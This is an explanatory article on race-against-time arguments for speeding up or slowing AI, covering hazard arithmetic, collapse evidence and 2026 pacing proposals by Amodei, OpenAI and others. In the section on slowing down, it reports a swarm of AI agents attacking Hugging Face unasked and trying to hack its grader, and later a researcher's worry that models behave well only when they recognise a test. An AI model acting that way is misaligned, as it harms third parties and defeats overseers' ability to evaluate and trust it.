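# Race-against-time arguments about AI and whether they support going faster or slower

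## The parts of a race-against-time argument

A race-against-time argument holds that people must finish some task before a deadline, and should therefore develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) faster or slower than they otherwise would. Some advocates want to go faster because they expect civilisation to break down, because better medicine could save people who are now dying, or because a rival is close behind. Others want to go slower because they expect AI to become dangerous before anyone has learned to control it.

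Race-against-time arguments are older than computers. The English novelist H. G. Wells (1920) wrote in the closing chapter of *The Outline of History*, on the future, "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." The First World War had just ended, and by education he meant bringing people everywhere to accept one law under a world government, since he thought that war would otherwise end human society. He admitted that he could not time the race, because he had no quantitative measure of how much people had to learn or how soon they could learn it.

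In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016) described a later form of the idea, a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. With earlier technologies, wisdom could lag behind because people could learn from their mistakes. They invented fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. Tegmark argued that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity's power has grown exponentially over several centuries and its wisdom has not kept up.

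AI can advance either side of this race. It is the newest and perhaps the largest addition to technology's power, but it might also help people govern themselves better. Two people who feel the same urgency can therefore disagree about whether to develop AI faster or slower.

### Five parts

A complete argument of this kind has five parts, and an advocate may well leave one or two of them unstated:

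1. **The deadline.** What event is coming, and when, or with what chance each year?
2. **The task.** What do people have to finish before it comes?
3. **The effect of AI's speed.** Does faster AI bring the deadline closer or push it back, and does it shorten the task?
4. **The loss.** What happens if the deadline passes with the task undone, and to whom?
5. **The pace.** Should AI go faster, or should people slow it? Slowing it can mean pacing, which is deliberately slowing development without stopping it, or a pause, which is a temporary halt to training or deploying some class of AI models.

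Acceleration improves the odds only if it shortens the task by more than it shortens the time available, so an argument that covers the task alone is incomplete. Suppose reforming the world's institutions needs 40 years and collapse will come in 30, so that the reform is ten years late. If faster AI cuts the reform to 25 years and the date of collapse doesn't change, the reform finishes with five years to spare. But if the same acceleration also unsettles societies and brings collapse forward to year 15, the reform is ten years late again. Ord raised a similar worry in the interview with Fitch, saying that mass unemployment from automation could raise international tension and leave people less able to handle other dangers.

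### Four deadlines

Most of the arguments use one of four deadlines.

- **Collapse.** Governance failure, the inability of governments and institutions to agree on or carry out measures against a danger they could reduce, will bring civilisation down unless something improves government first; Nossal (2026), in *Civ 2.0*, proposes AI-mediated governance as the remedy.
- **The death of people now alive.** About 170,000 people die every day, by the figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses, and medicine developed with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work) would come too late for anyone who dies before it arrives.
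- **A rival.** Another country or company may get ahead, so the front-runner must reach some level of AI capability before its lead, the time by which it is ahead, runs out.
- **AI outrunning safety work and law.** AI may become dangerous before researchers know how to make it safe and before legislators have rules in force.

Arguments about collapse, death or a rival usually favor speed because the deadline comes from outside AI development. People age at the same rate whatever AI companies do this year, so if AI is part of the cure, faster AI shortens the task without changing the deadline. A rival's progress also looks independent, but it is less so because the rival may speed up in response.

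When the fear is that AI will advance faster than safety work and law, AI progress itself sets the deadline. Slowing that progress postpones the deadline while safety researchers and legislators keep working. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the capability-control gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) represents the consequential things AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt those AI systems. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, that a widening gap may still leave a sufficient margin, and that an unchanging gap may already be unsafe.

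Each deadline usually goes with a particular pace, but there are exceptions. Someone who fears collapse can still want delay if they think AI itself will destabilise governments. Rivals can agree to slow down together. The capability-control gap can be narrowed by speeding up control as well as by slowing capability, and Tegmark asked for faster progress in wisdom, which could include using AI for safety research. Even Bostrom, who counts the daily deaths, favours a short pause before full deployment under many of his assumptions.

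### Faster development and faster deployment

"Faster AI" can mean faster development or faster deployment. Faster development means sooner training of more capable frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Faster deployment means getting existing models into hospitals, courts, ministries and laboratories sooner. A country could deploy existing models much more widely even if frontier development stopped.

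*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, considers a period in which AI that can substitute for human researchers compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. It proposes building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making, such as aids to negotiation and advice to decision-makers, early enough for them to be in wide use by the time that period is underway. It also recommends removing bureaucracy that makes advanced AI needlessly hard to use in government. Neither proposal requires training the next frontier model sooner. If the task in a collapse argument is better government, and existing models could do much of the work, then the argument supports deploying them and has little bearing on how fast to develop new ones. An advocate of faster development must also show that existing models are not good enough and that the next ones would be.

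Bostrom also distinguishes slowing the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) from delaying its deployment once it exists. He prefers quick development followed by a brief wait before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Without the wait, his position would look like plain accelerationism.

Development and deployment are connected in practice, since sales of deployed models help pay for training new ones. The two are still distinct, but this connection is a reason to check how more deployment would affect development.

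### Collapse and extinction

The loss also needs a careful definition. Civilisational collapse means a lasting, worldwide loss of the institutions and production that support most people. Extinction means that no human beings are left. Sienicki and Sienicki deny that global disruption automatically implies collapse, or that collapse automatically implies extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an event that ruined global institutions would not cause extinction unless some further mechanism killed every survivor.

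Collapse can also be recoverable or permanent. Ord described a permanent case to Fitch, in which a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that survivors remain foragers forever. A collapse lasting several centuries would be terrible, but people could still recover from it. Suppose collapse has a 50% chance of happening, and people would then have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and every other permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss by this route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. This 5% is the figure to compare with, say, a 10% chance that AI causes extinction. An advocate who uses the 50% figure instead, and concludes that AI is the safer bet, is comparing a mostly recoverable outcome with a permanent one.

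How much worse extinction is than a collapse that kills most people now alive depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, the collapse is nearly as bad. On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, extinction is far worse because it prevents all later generations from existing, while survivors of a collapse might rebuild.

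### State risk and transition risk

The deadline in a race-against-time argument is rarely a known date. More often, people face some chance of disaster every year. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Ord's *The Precipice* calls this transition risk, which is now the more common name.

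The background hazard is a state risk, the chance per year of a catastrophe that would occur without advanced AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The transition risk is the one-off chance that launching AGI or superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe.

Bostrom illustrates both with a heart patient. Without an operation, the patient runs a small risk of a fatal attack every day, and the risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but gives the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. A better surgeon may also become available if the patient waits. Bostrom offers this as an alternative to other writers' comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The surgical comparison is fairer because refusing surgery has a downside, while refusing to play Russian roulette does not, but it can't show which choice is better until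 someone estimates the risks of the disease and the operation.

State risk is a reason for speed if speed gets people out of the dangerous condition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) generalizes this argument. If the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means fewer years at each level, so passing through a dangerous stretch in ten years instead of twenty halves the hazard accumulated there. A 2025 version of the paper adds that standing still is not safe once any risky technology exists. However, the result concerns acceleration across all sectors at once, and the paper names exceptions, including cases where acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. Critics of rapid AI development think AI is such a case.

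Transition risk gives no such general reason. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing the transition. This is more exact than Fitch's suggestion to Ord that state risks need to be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible, which makes transition risk sound like a standing reason for caution. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the launch safer. How much it helps depends on the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction by which transition risk falls with each year of further work. At a rate of 10% a year, a transition risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. At a rate of zero, waiting adds background hazard without reducing transition risk.

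State risks and transition risks are harder to separate in practice. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that created a state risk that has lasted ever since. AGI might do the same, so a successful launch does not guarantee a low hazard afterwards. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual deployments, but he assumes a single launch because it makes the structure easier to see.

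### From a forecast to a yearly hazard

Forecasters usually give a probability over a period, such as "a 50% chance within 30 years". To weigh a delay one needs the chance per year. If the hazard h is constant, the chance of getting through T years without the catastrophe is e^(−hT). The probability P that it happens in that time is therefore 1 − e^(−hT), and solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

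where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance within 30 years, −ln(0.5) is 0.693, and dividing by 30 gives 0.023, or about 2.3% a year. For a 10% chance by 2100, counted from 2026, −ln(0.9) is 0.105, and dividing by 74 gives about 0.14% a year.

| Forecast | Yearly hazard | Chance of the event during a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within 30 years | 2.3% | 11% |
| 20% within 10 years | 2.2% | 11% |
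| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 0.7% |

The first two forecasts sound different but describe almost the same danger. The third describes a danger about one-sixteenth as large, so a delay that would be reckless under the first forecast might add little risk under the third. Dividing 50% by 30 gives 1.7% a year, which is too low, because at that hazard the chance over 30 years is only 39%. This shortcut introduces little error when the probability is small.

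The formula treats the danger as the same every year, but many people who predict collapse think it is growing. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in a straight line, with the total risk still 50% over 30 years, the first five years carry a risk of about 2%, and the last five carry a risk of about 19% for a civilisation that has survived until then. A short delay now would therefore add much less risk than the table shows, and a delay in the 2050s would add much more.

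Many estimates of catastrophe "by 2100" include catastrophes caused by AI. An estimate of the background hazard has to exclude these, or the danger of AI ends up counting as a reason to build it sooner. The formula also doesn't apply to transition risk, which arises at launch. If a launch has a 10% chance of going wrong, that chance is the same whether the launch happens next year or in 2060, unless safety work reduces it in the meantime.

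## How urgency is used to argue for faster and for slower AI

Advocates rarely state a yearly hazard. They say that a danger is close or growing, and that people must therefore hurry or hold back. The same person can feel both kinds of urgency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls on AI companies to slow down. The arguments are easier to compare as numbered premises, because each conclusion tends to depend mainly on one premise.

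### Faster, before institutions fail

Nossal makes the collapse argument about political and economic institutions as a whole, and calls the present order "Civ 1.0". It runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity's survival now depends on worldwide coordination, because climate change, arms races, inequality and globally networked technologies are dangers on that scale.
2. Existing institutions suit a fragmented, competitive world, and their structure makes them unable to manage such dangers.
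3. If nothing replaces them, humanity will fail the next "Great Filter", a barrier that few civilisations get past.
4. AI could mediate global decisions so that they serve both the biosphere and human welfare.
5. Therefore humanity needs an AI-mediated form of governance, "Civ 2.0".

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. If institutions are merely slow or badly led, people can reform them through ordinary politics, with AI as one of several aids. A wholly new system is necessary only if the structure of those institutions is at fault.

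Nossal's conclusion is about how to govern, so it supports faster AI development only if existing models can't mediate and later ones could. Nossal thinks the transition has already begun and that its direction will decide whether humanity survives, which is as much a reason to guide the transition as to speed it up.

Several well-known people in technology make a looser version of this argument. The investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that the alternative to trying AI was stagnation, and that a stagnant society eventually breaks down. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said that only AI and robotics can rescue the United States from its national debt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would be much more worried about society if AI were not on the way.

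Thiel and Musk start from the premise that there is too little growth and new technology. Nossal's first premise is nearly the reverse, that survival no longer depends on production or innovation. AI that can do research is a direct remedy for too little innovation, but if the trouble is too little coordination, a burst of new technology might give weak institutions even more to cope with. So the claim that "civilisation is in trouble and needs AI" can rest on two different arguments, and evidence for one may count against the other.

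### Faster, to save lives or to stay ahead

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)*, 2026). This argument from deaths during delay assumes that faster AI would bring cures sooner, and Bostrom's timing paper works out what that would mean for people alive today.

The rival argument has been official policy in Washington since at least July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The officials who wrote it describe a contest for global dominance, in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. They recommend removing regulations, issuing permits for data centres more quickly and enforcing export controls on advanced chips.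 Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Some country will soon build AI far more powerful than today's, whatever the United States does.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage over the others.
3. China is close enough to get there first if the United States slows down.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse for Americans than the dangers of moving fast.
5. Therefore the United States should speed up, and should remove whatever holds its companies back.

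Donald Trump summed up premise 2 as "Whoever wins AI, wins" during a visit to Ireland in September 2026. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express pairs this with a remark by his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If that is true, almost any risk is worth taking to stay ahead. If the advantage of coming first is instead large but temporary, premise 4 becomes much harder to defend, because the harm from an AI catastrophe might be permanent.

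Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have put this dependence into a mathematical model, which the same article summarises. Two players race, and four quantities determine what each should do: the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI (which may exceed the value of winning), and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which an agreement is rational for both. Trump's slogan and Bessent's remark amount to assuming that this advantage is at its maximum.

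China's government can make the same argument about the United States. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump rejected the same call because he wanted to win.

### Slower, so that safety work can catch up

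The case for pacing came together over a few months in 2026. In June Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, and no single company, should decide the pace, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An open letter in July had the title *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei made that phrase the name of a three-step plan, for which his reasoning was:

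1. Since about the summer of 2026 AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. Current models can be badly misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.
3. A more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage, and might be able to within 6 to 12 months.
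4. Researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly.
5. If companies slow down together, none of them need lose its commercial position, and the United States need not lose its lead.
6. Therefore they should slow the rate at which they improve their models.

Amodei supports premise 2 with an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the program grading its performance. The damage was small, but in premise 3 Amodei fears that a stronger swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

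By his own account, though, premise 4 is the decisive one. He thinks the proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If research on these models would not make their successors safer, a sceptic could accept everything he says about speed and danger and still reject the conclusion.

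The slow pace of legislation is a second source of urgency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the September essay, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he asks companies to agree on voluntary standards while the laws are still in progress.

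Amodei's plan starts with evaluators from outside organisations working inside each company, with access like an employee's, so that others can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments may need to help with this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei sets out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in between.

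Amodei accepts much of the rival argument. He doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake, so he pairs it with restrictions on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model). He thinks the United States could use part of its lead to slow down. If the lead were twelve months and slowing down took six, the United States would still be ahead, and export controls might add to the lead meanwhile. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking one country to slow down and widen its lead at once. The plan requires China to be unable to close the gap, which contradicts premise 3 of the rival argument.

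### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei published a second part of the essay on 30 November 2026. It begins from the idea that the risk from AI is not a fixed probability, because it depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the five principles he proposes for a law on frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
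- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later frontier models, except for safety work.
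- **Regulated pace.** The law would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period slows progress more when AI improves itself faster. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build its successor, and the successor cannot start work until after a three-month wait. The cycle then takes nine months instead of six, and progress falls by a third, from 2 generations a year to 1.3. If self-improvement had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to four, and progress would fall by three-quarters, from 12 generations a year to 3. In practice, people would do some of the next model's work during the wait, so the real reductions would be smaller. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*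 (2026).

He considered regulating the pace by capping the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities, but preferred capability thresholds. He gives no values for these thresholds and would leave that to a qualified agency, so the proposal's strictness depends largely on numbers that nobody has chosen yet. Meanwhile, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and bars each new model from capability research for the first 14 days after training.

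Amodei still opposes a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these reasons support different conclusions about a pause. If the fear of authoritarian states is the only serious obstacle to pausing, a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable, but if the benefits and the prospect of safe development are enough by themselves to justify continuing, even a universal pause would be a mistake. thezvi wants Amodei to say which he believes, and why he is confident that Anthropic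 could build such AI safely or would notice if it couldn't. The September plan makes it harder to tell which he believes, since its highest level of cooperation with China was a full pause.

### A ceiling that rises with safety

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their argument is:

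1. AI already speeds up science, helps to find medical treatments and strengthens national security, so development should continue.
2. People must keep control of their own future.
3. AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned.
4. Therefore there should be a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and the limit should rise only as safety methods and human abilities improve.

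Most of the disagreement with Amodei comes from premise 3. Amodei wants time for alignment research, and if that research succeeded, he would have much less reason to go slowly. Under Altman and Brockman's premise, a superintelligence could be too capable to accept even if it were aligned. Altman expects the immediate limits to come from alignment and from monitorability, which is how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. He leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

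OpenAI also proposes a condition instead of a date. A company would move past each capability threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, whether that took a month or ten years. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

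The statement also argues from rivalry, this time between companies. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that without shared standards, whoever takes more care falls behind. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It proposes a common rule as the remedy, whereas Trump proposes going faster. UA.News finds OpenAI much vaguer than Amodei about enforcement, because OpenAI explains neither the role of government nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

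### Slowing down in order to go faster

Altman says he accepts limits despite his love of technological acceleration. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Rao (2026) sees no conflict between limits and acceleration. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts the maxim that slow is smooth and smooth is fast.

An argument of this form goes as follows:

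1. What matters is how soon people have AI they can use, and a fast year or two means little if progress then stops.
2. An uncontrolled pace makes accidents more likely, and accidents bring shutdowns, bans and loss of trust.
3. Pacing costs less time than those interruptions would.
4. Therefore someone who wants AI as soon as possible should support pacing.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the numbers. Suppose a beneficial system would take ten years at full speed and eleven with pacing, and the chance of an accident that provokes a five-year ban is 30% at full speed and 5% with pacing. The expected time is 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5 years at full speed and 11 + 0.05 × 5 = 11.25 years with pacing, so pacing is slightly quicker. But if the chance of a ban at full speed were 20%, full speed would take 11 years and be quicker. Someone can make this argument without believing in a catastrophe, as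 long as they expect the public and governments to react strongly to a serious accident.

### Not at all, or not for many years

Other advocates think a slightly slower approach to superintelligence would end as badly as a fast one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In brief:

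1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, without designing its inner workings, and so they cannot choose what a superintelligence would want.
2. A superintelligence that wanted something other than human welfare would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people could not stop it.
3. The first serious failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
4. Researchers are nowhere near solving the problem with present methods.
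5. Therefore governments must prevent anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence.

Amodei could accept much of premises 2 and 3 as warnings, but he disputes premise 4 because he expects a year or two of research on current models to reduce the danger greatly. He thinks the rate of safety progress is high, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to zero for anything like present methods. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a two-year delay gains nothing, and the remaining choice is whether to launch at all.

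In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field is pessimistic because researchers are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Models are becoming too situationally aware, meaning too good at recognising the circumstances they are in, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is a test. The researcher expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human constraints, and expects models to seem aligned increasingly often even when they are not. If this is right, researchers will gain less and less of the insight that Amodei describes. The researcher welcomes outside oversight and international coordination, but thinks that pacing alone will not limit the long-term risk enough.

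In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, which is much longer than a year or two but short of a permanent ban. A delay that long needs a different defence from Amodei's. Its supporters have to show that safety research would keep producing results for many years, and that governments could keep the delay in place through several elections and changes of leadership. They must also accept more of the background hazard.

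Speaking of the companies' own warnings, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared their pursuit of superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The article also notes that Amodei had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Amodei treats a risk of that size as something careful work can reduce, while advocates of a ban see it as a reason to stop the work.

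### Bills and politics at the end of 2026

All these positions had reached Congress by December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar answered Amodei's second essay by saying that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they base their case on the claim that people will not learn to control such AI in time. Another 2026 bill would impose a moratorium on data centres. It would limit the supply of computing power without having to define how intelligent a model may be, but it could also hold back the deployment of existing models, which need data centres too.

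More moderate proposals resemble Amodei's principles. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some legislators want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their own systems after a breach. Legislators haven't yet agreed on which of these ideas should go into a final law or whether federal rules should override state rules. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from liability for harm.

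A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants Congress to halt all frontier AI development, and models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws. This race-against-time argument depends on Congress passing those laws before the pause ends.

Opponents of regulation also draw on history. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. According to Crooked Timber, Parliament introduced those laws for steam traction engines that might scare horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. Britain later abolished its speed limits for cars, in 1931. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934. The next year the government set and enforced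 a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Andreessen uses the comparison to warn against needless rules, but the longer history also shows the harm from having too few. Britain could correct its mistake after people had died, but advocates of a ban deny that anyone could do so with superintelligence.

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and take over in January 2027. Republicans led both houses for the previous two years and focused on supporting innovation, though some have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down.

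President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. He regards AI as critical to global competition and to the American stock market, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that Democrats align their bills with the legislative framework the White House issued in March. Under that framework, Congress would protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

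## Checking the claim that civilisation may collapse within decades

Nossal and others who want AI to rescue civilisation need a reason to think collapse is near. The evidence for a yearly risk of collapse comes from the history of fallen states, a computer model of the world economy, and forecasts.

### How collapse might happen

The simplest mechanism is a failure to cooperate. Suppose each of 100 equal countries could spend $10 billion to prevent $50 billion of damage that would be spread evenly across all 100. A country that acts alone pays $10 billion and saves itself only $0.5 billion, so none acts. If all acted, each would pay $10 billion and avoid $50 billion of damage. A treaty can solve the problem if governments can check on each other and punish cheating.

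This explains why a known danger might keep growing, but the danger must also be large enough to end civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that typical forecasts are for 3 to 4.5 degrees of warming by 2100 if governments take no significant action. For warming to threaten civilisation, he has to imagine that the climate is several times more sensitive, that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees, and perhaps also that geoengineering is impossible.

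Bostrom's main concern is a technology that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back. They have not drawn a black one so far, which he attributes to luck. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

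- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

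His central example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If physicists had discovered in 1933 that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough, governments could not have kept the secret or removed the materials. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people today.

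The world could be vulnerable even if destruction is not easy. A technology might reward whichever power strikes first, or give millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up. Scientists might also cause a disaster by accident. For the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

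Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also sets no date for a collapse, since a technology that would destroy civilisation might go undiscovered for 300 years. And if AI speeds up research, people will discover every technology sooner, including any that would destroy civilisation. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument for stronger policing and global governance, the two remedies he takes most seriously, than for faster invention.

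Crises can also spread. A war closes a shipping route, fuel and fertiliser become expensive, harvests shrink, exporters keep their grain at home, and governments fall in importing countries. Such links can change the odds of collapse. Suppose three shocks each have a 5% chance in a given year, and only all three together would bring down the system. If they are independent, that happens in one year out of 8,000. If the first shock raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, it happens in one year out of 80. But the same links can also limit the damage, since a country with a failed harvest can buy food abroad, and nobody has good data on how often a chain of failures stops by itself.

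A slower mechanism is population decline. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Chad Jones models new ideas as coming from people, so a shrinking population eventually means less progress. In his simplest model, if knowledge is growing at a rate g when the population starts to shrink at a rate n, knowledge will grow only by a further factor of e^(g/n). With g at 2% and n at 1%, this factor is e², or about 7.4, so living standards would level off at around seven times their starting point while the population dwindled. The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to almost stop for generations as the world economy shrinks, until groups with many children, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to replace the present culture.

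Jones and Hanson describe a loss that takes a century or more. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the 2080s. Population decline is therefore a poor reason to expect worldwide collapse within decades, although it already burdens countries such as Japan and Italy.

### Evidence from fallen states

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, studied past collapses for his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. He used the Mortality of States Index, which, according to the library service Hoopla, estimates the lifespans of more than 440 societies over five millennia. Kemp calls large societies built on hierarchy "Goliaths". Ikenberry (2026), reviewing the book for *Foreign Affairs*, lists the causes of collapse that Kemp finds repeatedly: territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

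Some of these causes are visible now. Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* reports Kemp's view that war becomes more likely as inequality rises, and cites figures from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world. The share of people living in countries that were becoming more autocratic rose from 7% in 2004 to 38% in 2024. This is evidence that government is getting worse, but many autocracies have lasted for centuries, so it doesn't show how likely collapse is.

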